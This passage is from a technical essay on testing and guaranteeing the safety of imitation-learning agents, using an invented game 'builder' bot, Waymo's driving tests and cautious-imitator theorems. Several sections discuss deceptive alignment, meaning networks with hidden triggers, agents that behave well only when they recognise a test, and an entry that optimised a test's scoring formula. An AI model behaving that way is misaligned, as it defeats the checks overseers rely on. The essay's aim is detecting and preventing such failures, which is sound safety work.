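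Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer couldn't make this adjustment because they don't know the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison on the same models with a scoring formula that accepts zeros. The importance sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because their searches had found no example. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

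Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes small random changes to them, and again keeps the closest. If a tenth pass each stage, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million. To choose the changes, the method needs a formula for how common different activations are. The method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. For strings of hexadecimal characters, some were much too low because the formula didn't match the model's real activations.

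QLD scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, while the new method usually scored better when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. A method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for a safety check, since a false alarm usually does less harm than false reassurance.

These experiments are still far from the builder example. The largest of the models had four layers, and a developer worried about a single bad token could block it. Wu and Hilton say that the behavior people worry about probably involves long sequences of actions. According to Parulekar and Liu, newer work by Angell and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of complete harmful answers to a fixed request. They altered a model's activations to make such answers common, then weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model. Parulekar and Liu also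 describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) that uses no samples. It calculates how activations are distributed in wide networks whose weights are random rather than trained, and can beat sampling even for rare events.

Wu and Hilton hope that estimates from activations will eventually work where searching fails. Their example is a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But we can estimate it as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

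They suggest a similar approach to deceptive alignment, where a network behaves well only in training. A developer would define a range of inputs so wide that anything the network might encounter in use has at least a tiny probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic act across that range. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the network could not commit such an act by accident.

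QLD could not do this for a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a signal inside the builder responds only to a secret word. If nobody uses the word while the developer is recording, the signal is zero in every recording, and therefore in every combination of recorded values. The estimate then leaves out whatever the word would make the builder do. A better method would have to work out from the network's weights what the signal could do. Without such a method, a developer can search for the word, but failing to find it doesn't show that no such word exists.

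## Stress tests that put agents and people in the same rare situations

A failed search for a secret word is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it.

A human-likeness score is not a severe test of the claim that a builder bricked into a cellar wrecks the house next door less than 1 percent of the time. Cellars are so rare in ordinary play that the builder would get nearly the same score if it wrecked the house every time.

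Staging 300 cellars is a severe test of the claim that a builder wrecks the house less than 1 percent of the time, since by the rule of three a builder with a rate of 1 percent or more would probably wreck at least one. But 300 cellars are too few to severely test whether the rate is below 0.1 percent, because a builder with a rate of exactly 0.1 percent would have a 74 percent chance of wrecking none.

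### Finding situations to stage

Developers can take rare situations from records of past incidents, derive them from a list of hazards, or use software to search for them.

A game company might use players' complaints as its records, while carmakers can use crash reports. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns crash reports into simulated scenes. The researchers start with 32,640 American reports, each with a diagram and a written account. The software first breaks each diagram into simpler pieces, because language models that can read images often misjudge where things are in a picture. Such a model then works out the roads, lanes and movements, and the software writes a map and a script for a driving simulator.

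The software also has to choose speeds and distances, so it searches for values that make the right vehicles collide in the right order and keep everyone else from colliding. The result is a possible version of the crash, which may differ from what actually happened. Records of human accidents are also unlikely to include errors that only a machine would make, such as mistaking a neighbor's wall for rock.

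Waymo's collision-avoidance tests rely more on a list of hazards. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that engineers build the list by combining types of road user, starting positions, maneuvers and road features, and dropping the combinations that can't lead to a conflict. They add complications such as low sun or a blocked view, then check the list against crash records and recordings of near-crashes. For San Francisco, they added a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck and a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk.

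Waymo then checked its list against 419 events from the road in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation had ended in a collision that another road user set off. The list did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking spot or driveway in a way the list didn't include. These events aren't a random sample of dangerous situations, so the list may have covered more or less than 75 percent of the dangers on the road. Waymo had done more than ten years of road testing, so the first list for a new kind of agent will probably have larger gaps.

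### Searching for failures

Software can look for situations that nobody has listed. A good early example comes from DeepMind, where Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents trained by reinforcement learning. A well-trained agent fails so rarely that a search has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers' solution was to learn from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent:

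1. During training, record how each episode started, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. Draw many possible starting conditions, and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with new starting conditions until the agent fails.

One kind of agent controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. A typical finished agent fell once in 110,000 random episodes, while the search found a fall after about 33. Random testing would have taken about three days to find a fall, while the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In the median case, random testing needed 3,100 times as many episodes as the search for the standing agents and 198 times as many for agents driving a simulated car.

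Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose situations for importance sampling. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate a standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence. When they compared 50 versions of the agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. The predictor helped them pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked using random testing.

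The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work otherwise. Imitation agents may sometimes break this assumption. An early version of the builder might dig through everything, which would help the search find walls that the finished builder still mistakes for rock. But the finished builder may also have learned from vandals' recordings to wreck the next house when it is standing in rubble. An early version that hadn't learned this wouldn't help the search find that failure.

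A newer method changes the surrounding traffic while the simulation is running. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a network to summarize the positions and speeds of two colliding vehicles in five numbers, so that similar crashes have similar summaries. When a simulated vehicle gets into a position that resembles a crash, the software adjusts the traffic model to bring the vehicle closer to that kind of crash. It does this in small steps so that the driving stays plausible.

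In highway simulations, this method produced collisions in 7.9 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the type of crash the software targeted. A simpler method, which chose the most dangerous of the traffic model's six most likely predictions, produced collisions in 1.7 to 4.5 percent of runs.

Despite the paper's title, its crash data did not come from real crashes. For the highway, the researchers combined recordings of cars that used the road at different times, placing them so that they would collide. They created 7,000 examples of each of three crash types. This method produces collisions efficiently, but a collision that resembles these examples may not resemble a real accident. It might also be one that no driver could have avoided, so the developer needs to know how a person would have done in the same scene.

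### An attentive driver in the same scene

Waymo makes this comparison using a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears. The researchers fitted the model's reaction times to recordings of real drivers. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the risk of serious injury fell by 84 percent when the model replaced the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake.

The model is better than any real driver in two ways. It never looks away, and it doesn't have to choose between braking and swerving, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best result.

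For its services in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenes, nearly half of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. It divided the scenes into 35 groups by type of conflict. The car had to do at least as well as the model in every group, in both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury, so a good record with cars that cut in could not make up for hitting cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the car passed, but they do not give the number of collisions, and Waymo was assessing its own product.

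Waymo also checks that its scenes can distinguish a good driver from a worse one. It slows the model's reactions by fixed amounts and reruns the scenes. If the slowed model does not collide significantly more often in a group of scenes, engineers add more scenes to that group. This is close to checking for severity in Mayo's sense, because it shows whether a driver who reacts too slowly would probably fail.

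However, like the Driving Intelligence Test, this procedure favors scenes that are hard for people. Waymo uses other tests to find failures in easy scenes. The builder's developer would have to stage easy scenes deliberately, such as leaving a cellar without wrecking the house next door, which most players would easily do.

The comparison also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so it doesn't measure how well a driver avoids conflicts in the first place. This limitation matters for a claim Waymo made after one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had minor injuries. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Hits Child Near Elementary School*, the company said its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If the modeled human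 started at the same speed as the car, the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

Waymo has since developed a new virtual driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents, Dent (2026) reported in June in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, had published a detailed model of human collision avoidance the year before, in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver has human limits. It judges distance from how large the other vehicle looks, and can't notice that the vehicle is getting closer until its apparent size grows fast enough. It expects others to obey traffic rules, makes a new plan only after enough surprising evidence accumulates,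 and takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

The researchers adjusted this model to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They tested it with the same settings in a third, where a car fails to yield at an intersection. They report that it reproduced human behavior closely. A model that only fitted the first two conflicts could easily have failed there, so the result is better evidence than a good fit to the original data. But three kinds of conflict are far fewer than Waymo's 35 groups.

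The builder's developer doesn't need a model of a person, because it can wall 300 volunteers into virtual cellars and observe what they do. Putting drivers into real emergencies would be dangerous.

### Rare scenes scored by human raters

Another option is to ask people to judge what the agent proposes to do. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo published that year for this purpose. The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of unusual driving situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling in front of the car. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, software picked out 0.1 percent as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, or about 0.03 percent of all the driving.

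For each scene, trained raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They take off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. An agent whose path stays close enough to a rated path receives that path's score. At higher speeds, the limits after five seconds are 1.8 meters to the side and 7.2 meters along the road. Beyond those limits, the score falls quickly, but never below 4. If several rated paths are nearby, the agent receives the highest resulting score.

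This system accepts several good responses to the same danger. It also allows a car to leave the road to avoid a crash, which many automatic scores penalize. Across 19 entries in Waymo's competition, the raters' scores were only loosely related to average displacement error, the average distance from the recorded path. One of the entries closest to that path had a lower rater score than most of the others.

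But because the minimum score is 4, a rare disaster barely lowers an agent's average. Suppose an agent scores 8 in 99 percent of scenes and proposes driving into a crowd in the rest, scoring 4. Its average is 7.96, just 0.04 below that of an agent that always scores 8. Published entries ranged from about 7.5 to 8.0, so an average can hide the worst behavior even on a dataset made entirely of rare scenes. The agents also only propose a path and never drive it, so the test can't show how they recover from their own mistakes.

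### Scores for each class of situation

Even among rare scenes, some types are much more common than others. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer dataset, has 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as unusual. Roadworks make up a large share of them, and 81.3 percent have a difficulty score of 5 or 6, meaning the driver has to adjust but is not in immediate danger. Only 0.4 percent, about 80 clips, score 9 or 10, so an agent could fail all of them with little effect on its average.

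The remedy is to score each class of situation separately. In this invented example, the builder and people face the same three classes:

| Situation | Share of test | People wreck a house | Builder wrecks a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside with a clear path | 98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fallen into a courtyard | 1.9% | 1% | 2% |
| Bricked into a cellar | 0.1% | 3% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 0.12% | 0.18% |

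The reverse KL between the averages is only about 0.0001 nats, but in the cellar alone it is 0.75 nats. A developer would see the problem immediately by reporting the divergence within each class, or for the worst class instead of the mean.

The worst class can look bad by chance, though. Suppose a builder has the same true failure rate of 1 percent in each of 20 classes, and the developer runs 300 tests in each. About half the time, at least one class will have seven or more failures, a rate of at least 2.3 percent. The developer should repeat the tests in that class before concluding that its true failure rate is higher.

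Waymo's record on public roads shows how an overall crash rate can miss failures in rare situations. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the company's driverless cars were in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about crashes overall, but Jalopnik reports that a school district in Austin counted 20 times in 2025 when driverless taxis passed a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, and that the problem continued after Waymo updated its software. Passing a bus rarely causes a crash, so it hardly affects the crash rate. People do it too, so a fair comparison would need the human rate at the same stops.

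Developers can also average only the worst few percent of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Suppose one builder breaks one of its neighbors' blocks in every run, while another breaks none in 990 of 1,000 runs and 100 in each of the other ten. Both average one block a run, but in the worst 1 percent of runs the first averages one and the second averages 100. This measure distinguishes small damage from disasters, but here it depends on only ten runs, and it doesn't account for disasters that didn't occur in the 1,000 runs.

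### A test program with 20 classes

The builder's developer could combine these methods in a test program with 20 classes of rare situation. In one, somebody bricks the builder into a cellar. In others, it falls into a courtyard, stands in the rubble of a wrecked house, or runs out of stone beside a neighbor's wall. The developer would run each class 300 times, varying details such as the materials, the time of day and the size of the room, because repeating an identical scene would show only what the builder does in that scene.

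Suppose the builder never breaks another player's block in the 6,000 runs. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the builder's failure rate in any one class is below 1 percent for cellars like those tested.

A statement about all 20 classes needs more care. Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low could be as high as 64 percent. The usual correction is to divide the 5 percent among the classes, which allows each a 0.25 percent chance of error. The limit p for each class then satisfies

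(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.0025

which gives p ≈ 2 percent. The developer can say with 95 percent confidence that all 20 rates are below 2 percent. To bring this limit down to 1 percent would take about 600 runs per class.

The developer can keep the 1 percent limit without more runs by committing, before testing, to a single pass or fail for the whole program, with one broken block in any class meaning failure. A builder with a rate of 1 percent or more in even one class would then have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. But the developer can't try again with a slightly changed builder and report only the success, because if ten equally faulty builders each have a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 40 percent of the time.

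The 6,000 runs also give a much lower limit, about 0.05 percent, for the average failure rate over all 20 classes. But a builder that fails in 1 percent of cellars and nowhere else has exactly that average.

### What the 6,000 runs leave out

This program doesn't limit what the builder does in situations outside its twenty classes, such as being dropped down a well. Automated search can help find new classes before release. After release, the developer can compare each new incident with the list, as Waymo does. The share of incidents that the list doesn't cover gives a rough estimate of how incomplete it is. Waymo also starts in a small area with limited conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. A game company could similarly release the builder on one supervised server first.

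The builder might also behave differently in staged scenes, even without scheming, because its choices depend on recent frames. If a test starts in the cellar, the builder never sees a neighbor laying the bricks, which it would see in real play. The developer should therefore stage the events leading up to the cellar too. The developer can also train a classifier to tell staged recordings from ordinary ones. If the classifier can tell them apart, the builder may be able to as well.

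Waymo addresses a similar problem by repeating about 70 of its simulated scenes on a test track with dummies. It requires the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track. This checks the simulator, but the track scenes are staged too, so a network that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, as in the deceptive alignment argument, could pass both. To make the test harder to recognize, the game company could set up cellars without warning during ordinary play and restore any damaged houses from a backup. Good behavior there would be better evidence, though the builder might still have recognized the test.

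Developers can also train an agent to score well on the test. Poutine, an entry in Waymo's competition, used the raters' scoring formula as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored highest among the published entries. Waymo kept the ratings for the test scenes secret, so Poutine could not have memorized them, but it could still have learned habits that the formula rewards whether or not they make driving safer.

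New scenes for each test make memorization harder, but they also make successive versions of an agent harder to compare, which is one reason Waymo keeps a fixed library. A developer can run both a fixed set and a fresh one. An outside tester could also keep whole classes of scene secret, much as Zhang and colleagues tested their drivers on 11 types of scene that none had practiced. If the builder does well in the 15 classes it trained on but wrecks houses in five others, it has probably learned to handle those 15 situations without learning to leave other players' houses alone.

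## Guarantees that hold in the worst case

If the builder fails in five classes of situation that it never practiced, its developer can add those five to the training, but other classes will remain that nobody has listed. A mathematical guarantee can cover them because it applies to every situation that meets its assumptions. Its usefulness depends on whether a real agent can meet those assumptions.

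### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that acts only as far as every plausible model of its demonstrator would allow. It works like this:

1. Start with a set of possible models of the demonstrator, and give each a weight for how plausible it is.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action. Then rescale the weights so they add up to 1.
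3. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
5. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. Use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

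Suppose somebody has bricked the builder into a cellar and it has three plausible models of its demonstrator:

| | Dig up through the ceiling | Dig through the house | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The builder acting by itself | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.4, so the builder asks for help with probability 0.6. If model A is correct, the house is safe, even though the builder can't yet tell that A is correct.

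While the true model remains among the kept ones, no action can become more than twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control. The builder's own probability of taking an action is never above the demonstrator's, and asking for help can add at most the demonstrator's probability again. In the example, the demonstrator waits with probability 0.1 under any of the models. The builder waits on its own with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.6, so the total probability of waiting is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16. Because the cap is relative to what people actually do, an action they rarely take stays rare at each step. But the cap applies to each step separately, so over a long session these factors can multiply into a very large one.

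### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, she picks "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 probabilities give the imitator 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her to start with. A client leaves if some other set of tastes explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's real tastes do. That happens immediately if a restaurant lacks something the client always insists on.

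In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. In most steps no client makes a request, and all the models agree on what to do. About 12,300 steps per run do include a request, and the imitator asked for help in about 4 percent of those. Twenty runs are too few to show that losing a client is rare, because the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent of runs (at 95 percent confidence).

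### How unlikely an event has to be

The paper's main theorem says that if an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator in control, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control. Let q be the probability of the event under the demonstrator and t the number of steps. While the true model stays among the kept ones, the probability of the event under the imitator is at most

t²s / ( log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)) )³

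where x = t²s/(27q) and s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12). Here |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's starting weight. As q shrinks toward zero, x grows and the limit also falls toward zero, but it falls slowly because q appears only inside a logarithm.

The travel agency has 17 actions (16 possible recommendations and doing nothing), and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, then w = 1/531,441 and

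s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.17 × 10⁵⁰

For 32,768 steps, t²s is about 2.33 × 10⁵⁹. The limit is below 1 only if the expression in the outer brackets is greater than the cube root of t²s, which is about 6.15 × 10¹⁹. That expression is almost exactly log(1/q), so the theorem gives a useful limit only for events with a probability below about e^(−6.15 × 10¹⁹), a decimal with about 27 billion billion zeros after the point.

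Nothing that can happen in the travel agency is that unlikely. The least common request has a probability of 1/16 at each step, and the least common answer the demonstrator might give has a probability of at least 1/81. Any possible history of 32,768 steps therefore has a probability of at least (1/1,296)^32,768, or about e^(−235,000). So for a run of this length, the theorem limits only events that are impossible under the demonstrator.

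For those events, the design gives a much better guarantee. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the true model assigns it zero probability, and so does the imitator as long as it keeps that model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, which here is about five in a billion. If a client always insists on a Michelin star, the chance that the imitator ever leaves out that requirement has the same limit. Showing this by testing would take more than 500 million runs without a failure.

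The guarantee for impossible events covers only what the demonstrators would never do. The players in the builder's video wreck a building on one visit in 1,000, so the guarantee doesn't cover wrecking a building. A company could hire demonstrators it believes would never wreck one, but the guarantee would apply only if the company were right about them.

The theorem's bound is also very loose. In one step, the probability of any action is at most the demonstrator's probability times a factor of 1 plus the probability of asking for help. In a run where the probabilities of asking add up to 487, these factors multiply to at most e^487. This is vastly lower than the theorem's figure, but still too large to give a useful limit on an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post announcing the paper, the researchers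 said they thought their bounds "could be made much tighter".

They also suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while at first, which should raise the true model's weight. But even if that weight rose to one-half and the developer set α to 0.01, the theorem would apply only to events with a probability below about e^(−1,000,000), and no possible event in the travel agency is that rare either.

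### What the imitator needs in order to work

The proofs assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly. If none does, the kept models may all make the same wrong prediction, and the imitator will then act on it without asking. This could easily happen to the builder, because models that use only recent frames can't match a player who remembers who built the house next door. Those models might all predict that people dig through the wall as if it were rock. Cohen and colleagues accept that an exact match is infeasible in many settings. They think it plausible, but don't prove, that a close approximation would be enough if it rarely causes the bad event itself.

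The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. But players who recognize a bot may wall it into a cellar for fun, which they might not do to a person.

Somebody also has to be available to answer when an agent asks for help. A company that trained its agent on web video has no demonstrators on call, and if an update trapped a million builders, they might all ask at once. A commenter on the announcement raised a similar worry about many cautious systems stopping at the same time.

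Another comment concerned how often the imitator would have to ask. Suppose it has N models, one of which is true, and faces N decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with all the other models. The imitator always sees one model disagreeing with the rest and can't tell whether that model is wrong or the only correct one, so it has to ask at all N decisions. With as many models as in the travel agency example, that would be more than half a million questions.

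One of the paper's authors agreed with this reasoning but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world, because most wrong models would soon make mistakes about ordinary things and each of the demonstrator's actions would eliminate many of them. That seems right for models that are simply inaccurate, but it doesn't address models that predict people perfectly except on a few chosen occasions, like the hidden schemers that Cohen and Hutter argue training would not favor. The commenters disagreed about how much weight such models would have compared with the true one. If these models have far more weight, the imitator could need an impractical amount of help.

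### Making KL limits reliable again

Limiting the reverse KL divergence from a reward-seeking agent to an ordinary imitator can still let the agent behave very differently from people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using a cautious imitator as the base instead.

Reverse KL depends on the agent's probabilities divided by the base's. While the cautious imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. If its divergence from the imitator is below 10 nats, its divergence from the demonstrator is too.

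This restores the link between the imitator and people, but a divergence limit of 10 nats still allows an agent to destroy towns far more often than people do. The result is strongest for actions people never take, because any chance of the agent taking one would make the divergence infinite.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no behavior is within the limit, because the kept models' predictions differ so much that the cautious imitator gives every action a very low probability. The agent then has to be allowed to decline to act, and ideally to ask a person for help.

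### Practical approximations

Nobody can run the cautious imitator with a realistic set of models, and Cohen and colleagues call finding a tractable version an open question. One substitute is to train several networks on the same data and ask for help when they disagree. Some earlier experiments found that this made imitators more robust, though only in environments that restart after a failure. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Ten builders trained on the same video might all learn to dig through whatever is in front of them, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that digging is safe.

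An agent can also ask for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the agent a measure of the distance between situations and assume that what it learns in one carries over to others nearby. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches that of its human mentor, even if some mistakes are permanent, while it asks for help less and less often.

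The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions, n, needed to describe a situation grows. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall falls to 1 percent after 100 million steps if n is 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps if n is 10. An image on a screen contains thousands of numbers. The distance measure also has to separate a neighbor's stone wall from a similar-looking cliff.

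In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies agents that can decline to act instead of asking a mentor for help, since a capable mentor may be too expensive to keep available. This would suit the builder in the cellar, where standing still harms nobody, but not a car in the middle of a junction.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same caution to predicting the consequences of an action instead of what a person would do. For each of many theories of how the world works, their system multiplies the theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts. The system then uses the harm prediction of the theory with the highest product. Suppose one theory, with plausibility 0.9, is that a wall is rock and digging does no harm. Another, with plausibility 0.1, is that the wall belongs to a neighbor and digging certainly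 does harm. Averaging the two predictions by plausibility gives a risk of 10 percent. The cautious method uses the second theory, because 0.1 × 1 is greater than 0.9 × 0. This gives a risk of 100 percent, so a guardrail would block the digging.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof again requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and the basic result doesn't specify how much data is enough. The system also needs information about what counts as harm, and they leave how to produce it to future work.

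### Blocking unsafe actions

A developer can also restrict an agent's actions directly. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) applies this approach to a simulated car on a highway. A network trained on human driving proposes an acceleration, and a final layer changes the proposal if it isn't safe.

An acceleration counts as safe if the car would still have some way to avoid a collision afterward, up to the end of a fixed period, whatever the other cars do within their physical limits. To find safe ones, the software does the following at each step:

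1. Divide the possible accelerations, forward and sideways, into a grid of boxes.
2. Take the acceleration at the center of a box and simulate what would happen if the car followed it with a fallback maneuver, such as an emergency stop or a swerve.
3. Work out everywhere the other cars could get to in the meantime. The center is safe if at least one fallback maneuver keeps clear of all those places and stays on the road.
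4. Check that the remaining gap is large enough to make the whole box safe as well as its center.
5. If the proposed acceleration is in a safe box, leave it alone. Otherwise, move it into the nearest safe box.

Step 4 relies on a limit on how fast the gap can change. For example, if changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² can shrink the gap by at most 4 meters, and the center of the box leaves a gap of 2 meters, then every acceleration within 0.5 m/s² of the center is safe. This limit can grow exponentially over longer periods, so the boxes may have to be very small.

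The car also stores the last fallback maneuver that passed the check. If it finds no safe box at the next step, it performs that maneuver. So a car that starts with a safe plan always has one and can't collide before the period ends.

The guarantee holds only if the developer gives the software a correct model of how the car moves, the exact positions of the other cars and how hard they can accelerate. Geiger and Straehle also removed starting situations that were already unsafe. They ignored cars behind the one being tested because protecting against every possible move by a driver behind would make the car too cautious. They acknowledge that planning for the worst case can still make it too cautious.

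They tested the method on recordings of real highway traffic, with the other cars repeating their recorded movements. These are the results for one of the two kinds of network they used:

| Training | Average displacement error | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.47 | 13% |
| Imitation with a penalty for crashing | 0.48 | 22% |
| Imitation with the safety layer | 0.60 | 0% |
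| Imitation, with the layer added afterward | 0.60 | 0% |

The driver that crashed or left the road in about one run in eight had a lower average displacement error than the one that never did, so it was more human by that measure. Adding the layer to the other kind of network had a similar effect, raising the error from 0.44 to 0.57 and reducing the failure rate from 11 percent to zero.

### Why the layer should be there during training

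Adding the layer after training requires less computation and prevents the same collisions, but it can make the driver a much worse imitator. In Geiger and Straehle's example, a driver that occasionally drifts out of position learns during training to recover by passing through a situation that the layer would forbid. Once the layer is added, the driver's only remaining option is to pull onto the side strip. It never went there in training, so it hasn't learned how to leave and stays there for the rest of the run.

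Suppose training brings the imitator's average behavior within a total variation distance ε of the demonstrator's, and each of T steps carries a penalty of at most 1. If the layer is present throughout, the imitator's total penalty differs from the demonstrator's by at most 2εT. If the layer is added after training, in some cases the difference is proportional to εT² until it reaches the order of T, which resembles the compounding error of ordinary cloning. When ε is 0.001 and T is 1,000, the difference is at most 2 with the layer present throughout, but can be hundreds of times larger with the layer added afterward.

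These are worst cases. In the highway experiment, the layer added afterward gave almost the same displacement error as the layer used throughout.

### Agents that see only images

A safety filter needs the state of the world as input, but the builder gets only the image on its screen. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) calls extending these filters to images "an outstanding challenge". Its method uses the filter as a second teacher during training.

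The network learns to race from images by copying an expert program that has access to the car's exact state. A second network estimates the probability p that the car's next state will be safe, meaning that the car can still finish from there without breaking a constraint, for example by leaving the track. Training adds a penalty of −λ log p to the usual penalty for differing from the expert, where λ sets the weight given to safety. This added penalty is small when p is close to one and becomes very large as p approaches zero.

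The researchers train the second network by labeling every state in a successful run as safe. They label states from failed runs as unsafe unless states from successful runs surround them, since a car that eventually crashes may have been driving safely for most of the lap. The method can therefore learn from demonstrations that include failures. In simulation, it broke constraints less often than ordinary cloning. But it offers no worst-case guarantee, because the safety estimate is a learned prediction and nothing blocks an unsafe action after training.

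The builder's developer has an easier option. The game's server records who placed every block, so it can reject any attempt by the builder to break somebody else's, regardless of what the builder sees on its screen. This safety layer has perfect information and guarantees that the builder won't dig through a neighbor's wall, though preventing it from bricking up the door would need a separate rule. A robot or an agent that operates office software usually has no server that records what belongs to whom.

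### Checking a network over a whole region of inputs

Formal verification proves that no input in a stated region makes a network give a certain output. Testing can only try some of those inputs, so it could miss one that triggers the output.

Suppose a tiny network looks at the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and strikes a wall if its score is above zero. The score is

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) − 0.3

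A developer wants to prove that the network never strikes when both brightnesses are between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity through the network. The difference between the pixels is between −0.2 and 0.2, so each of the first two terms is between 0 and 0.2. Adding the highest values gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is above zero, so this method can't rule out a strike.

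But the two terms can't both be positive, because x can't be both brighter and darker than y. The verifier can therefore check the case where x is at least as bright as y separately from the case where x is darker. In each case one term is zero, so the highest possible score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. This means the network doesn't strike on any of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

Splitting into cases also makes verification hard for large networks. Many networks consist of units like these two terms, which are each either on or off. The cloned highway driver that Jiang and colleagues tested had only two layers of 64 units, but if its units were of this kind, they would have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of on and off, about 3 × 10³⁸. Verifiers skip most of these combinations when the region is small, because most units then stay on or stay off throughout it. In a larger region or network,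 more units could be either on or off, so how large a network a developer can verify depends on the region as well as the computer.

For an agent that sees images, describing the region is at least as hard. A developer can define a region by taking one picture of a cellar and letting each pixel become slightly lighter or darker, but nobody can write down the range of pixel values that covers every cellar next to a neighbor's house and nothing else. A proof for one picture would show that a flickering torch can't make the builder strike, but it wouldn't cover a cellar of a different shape.

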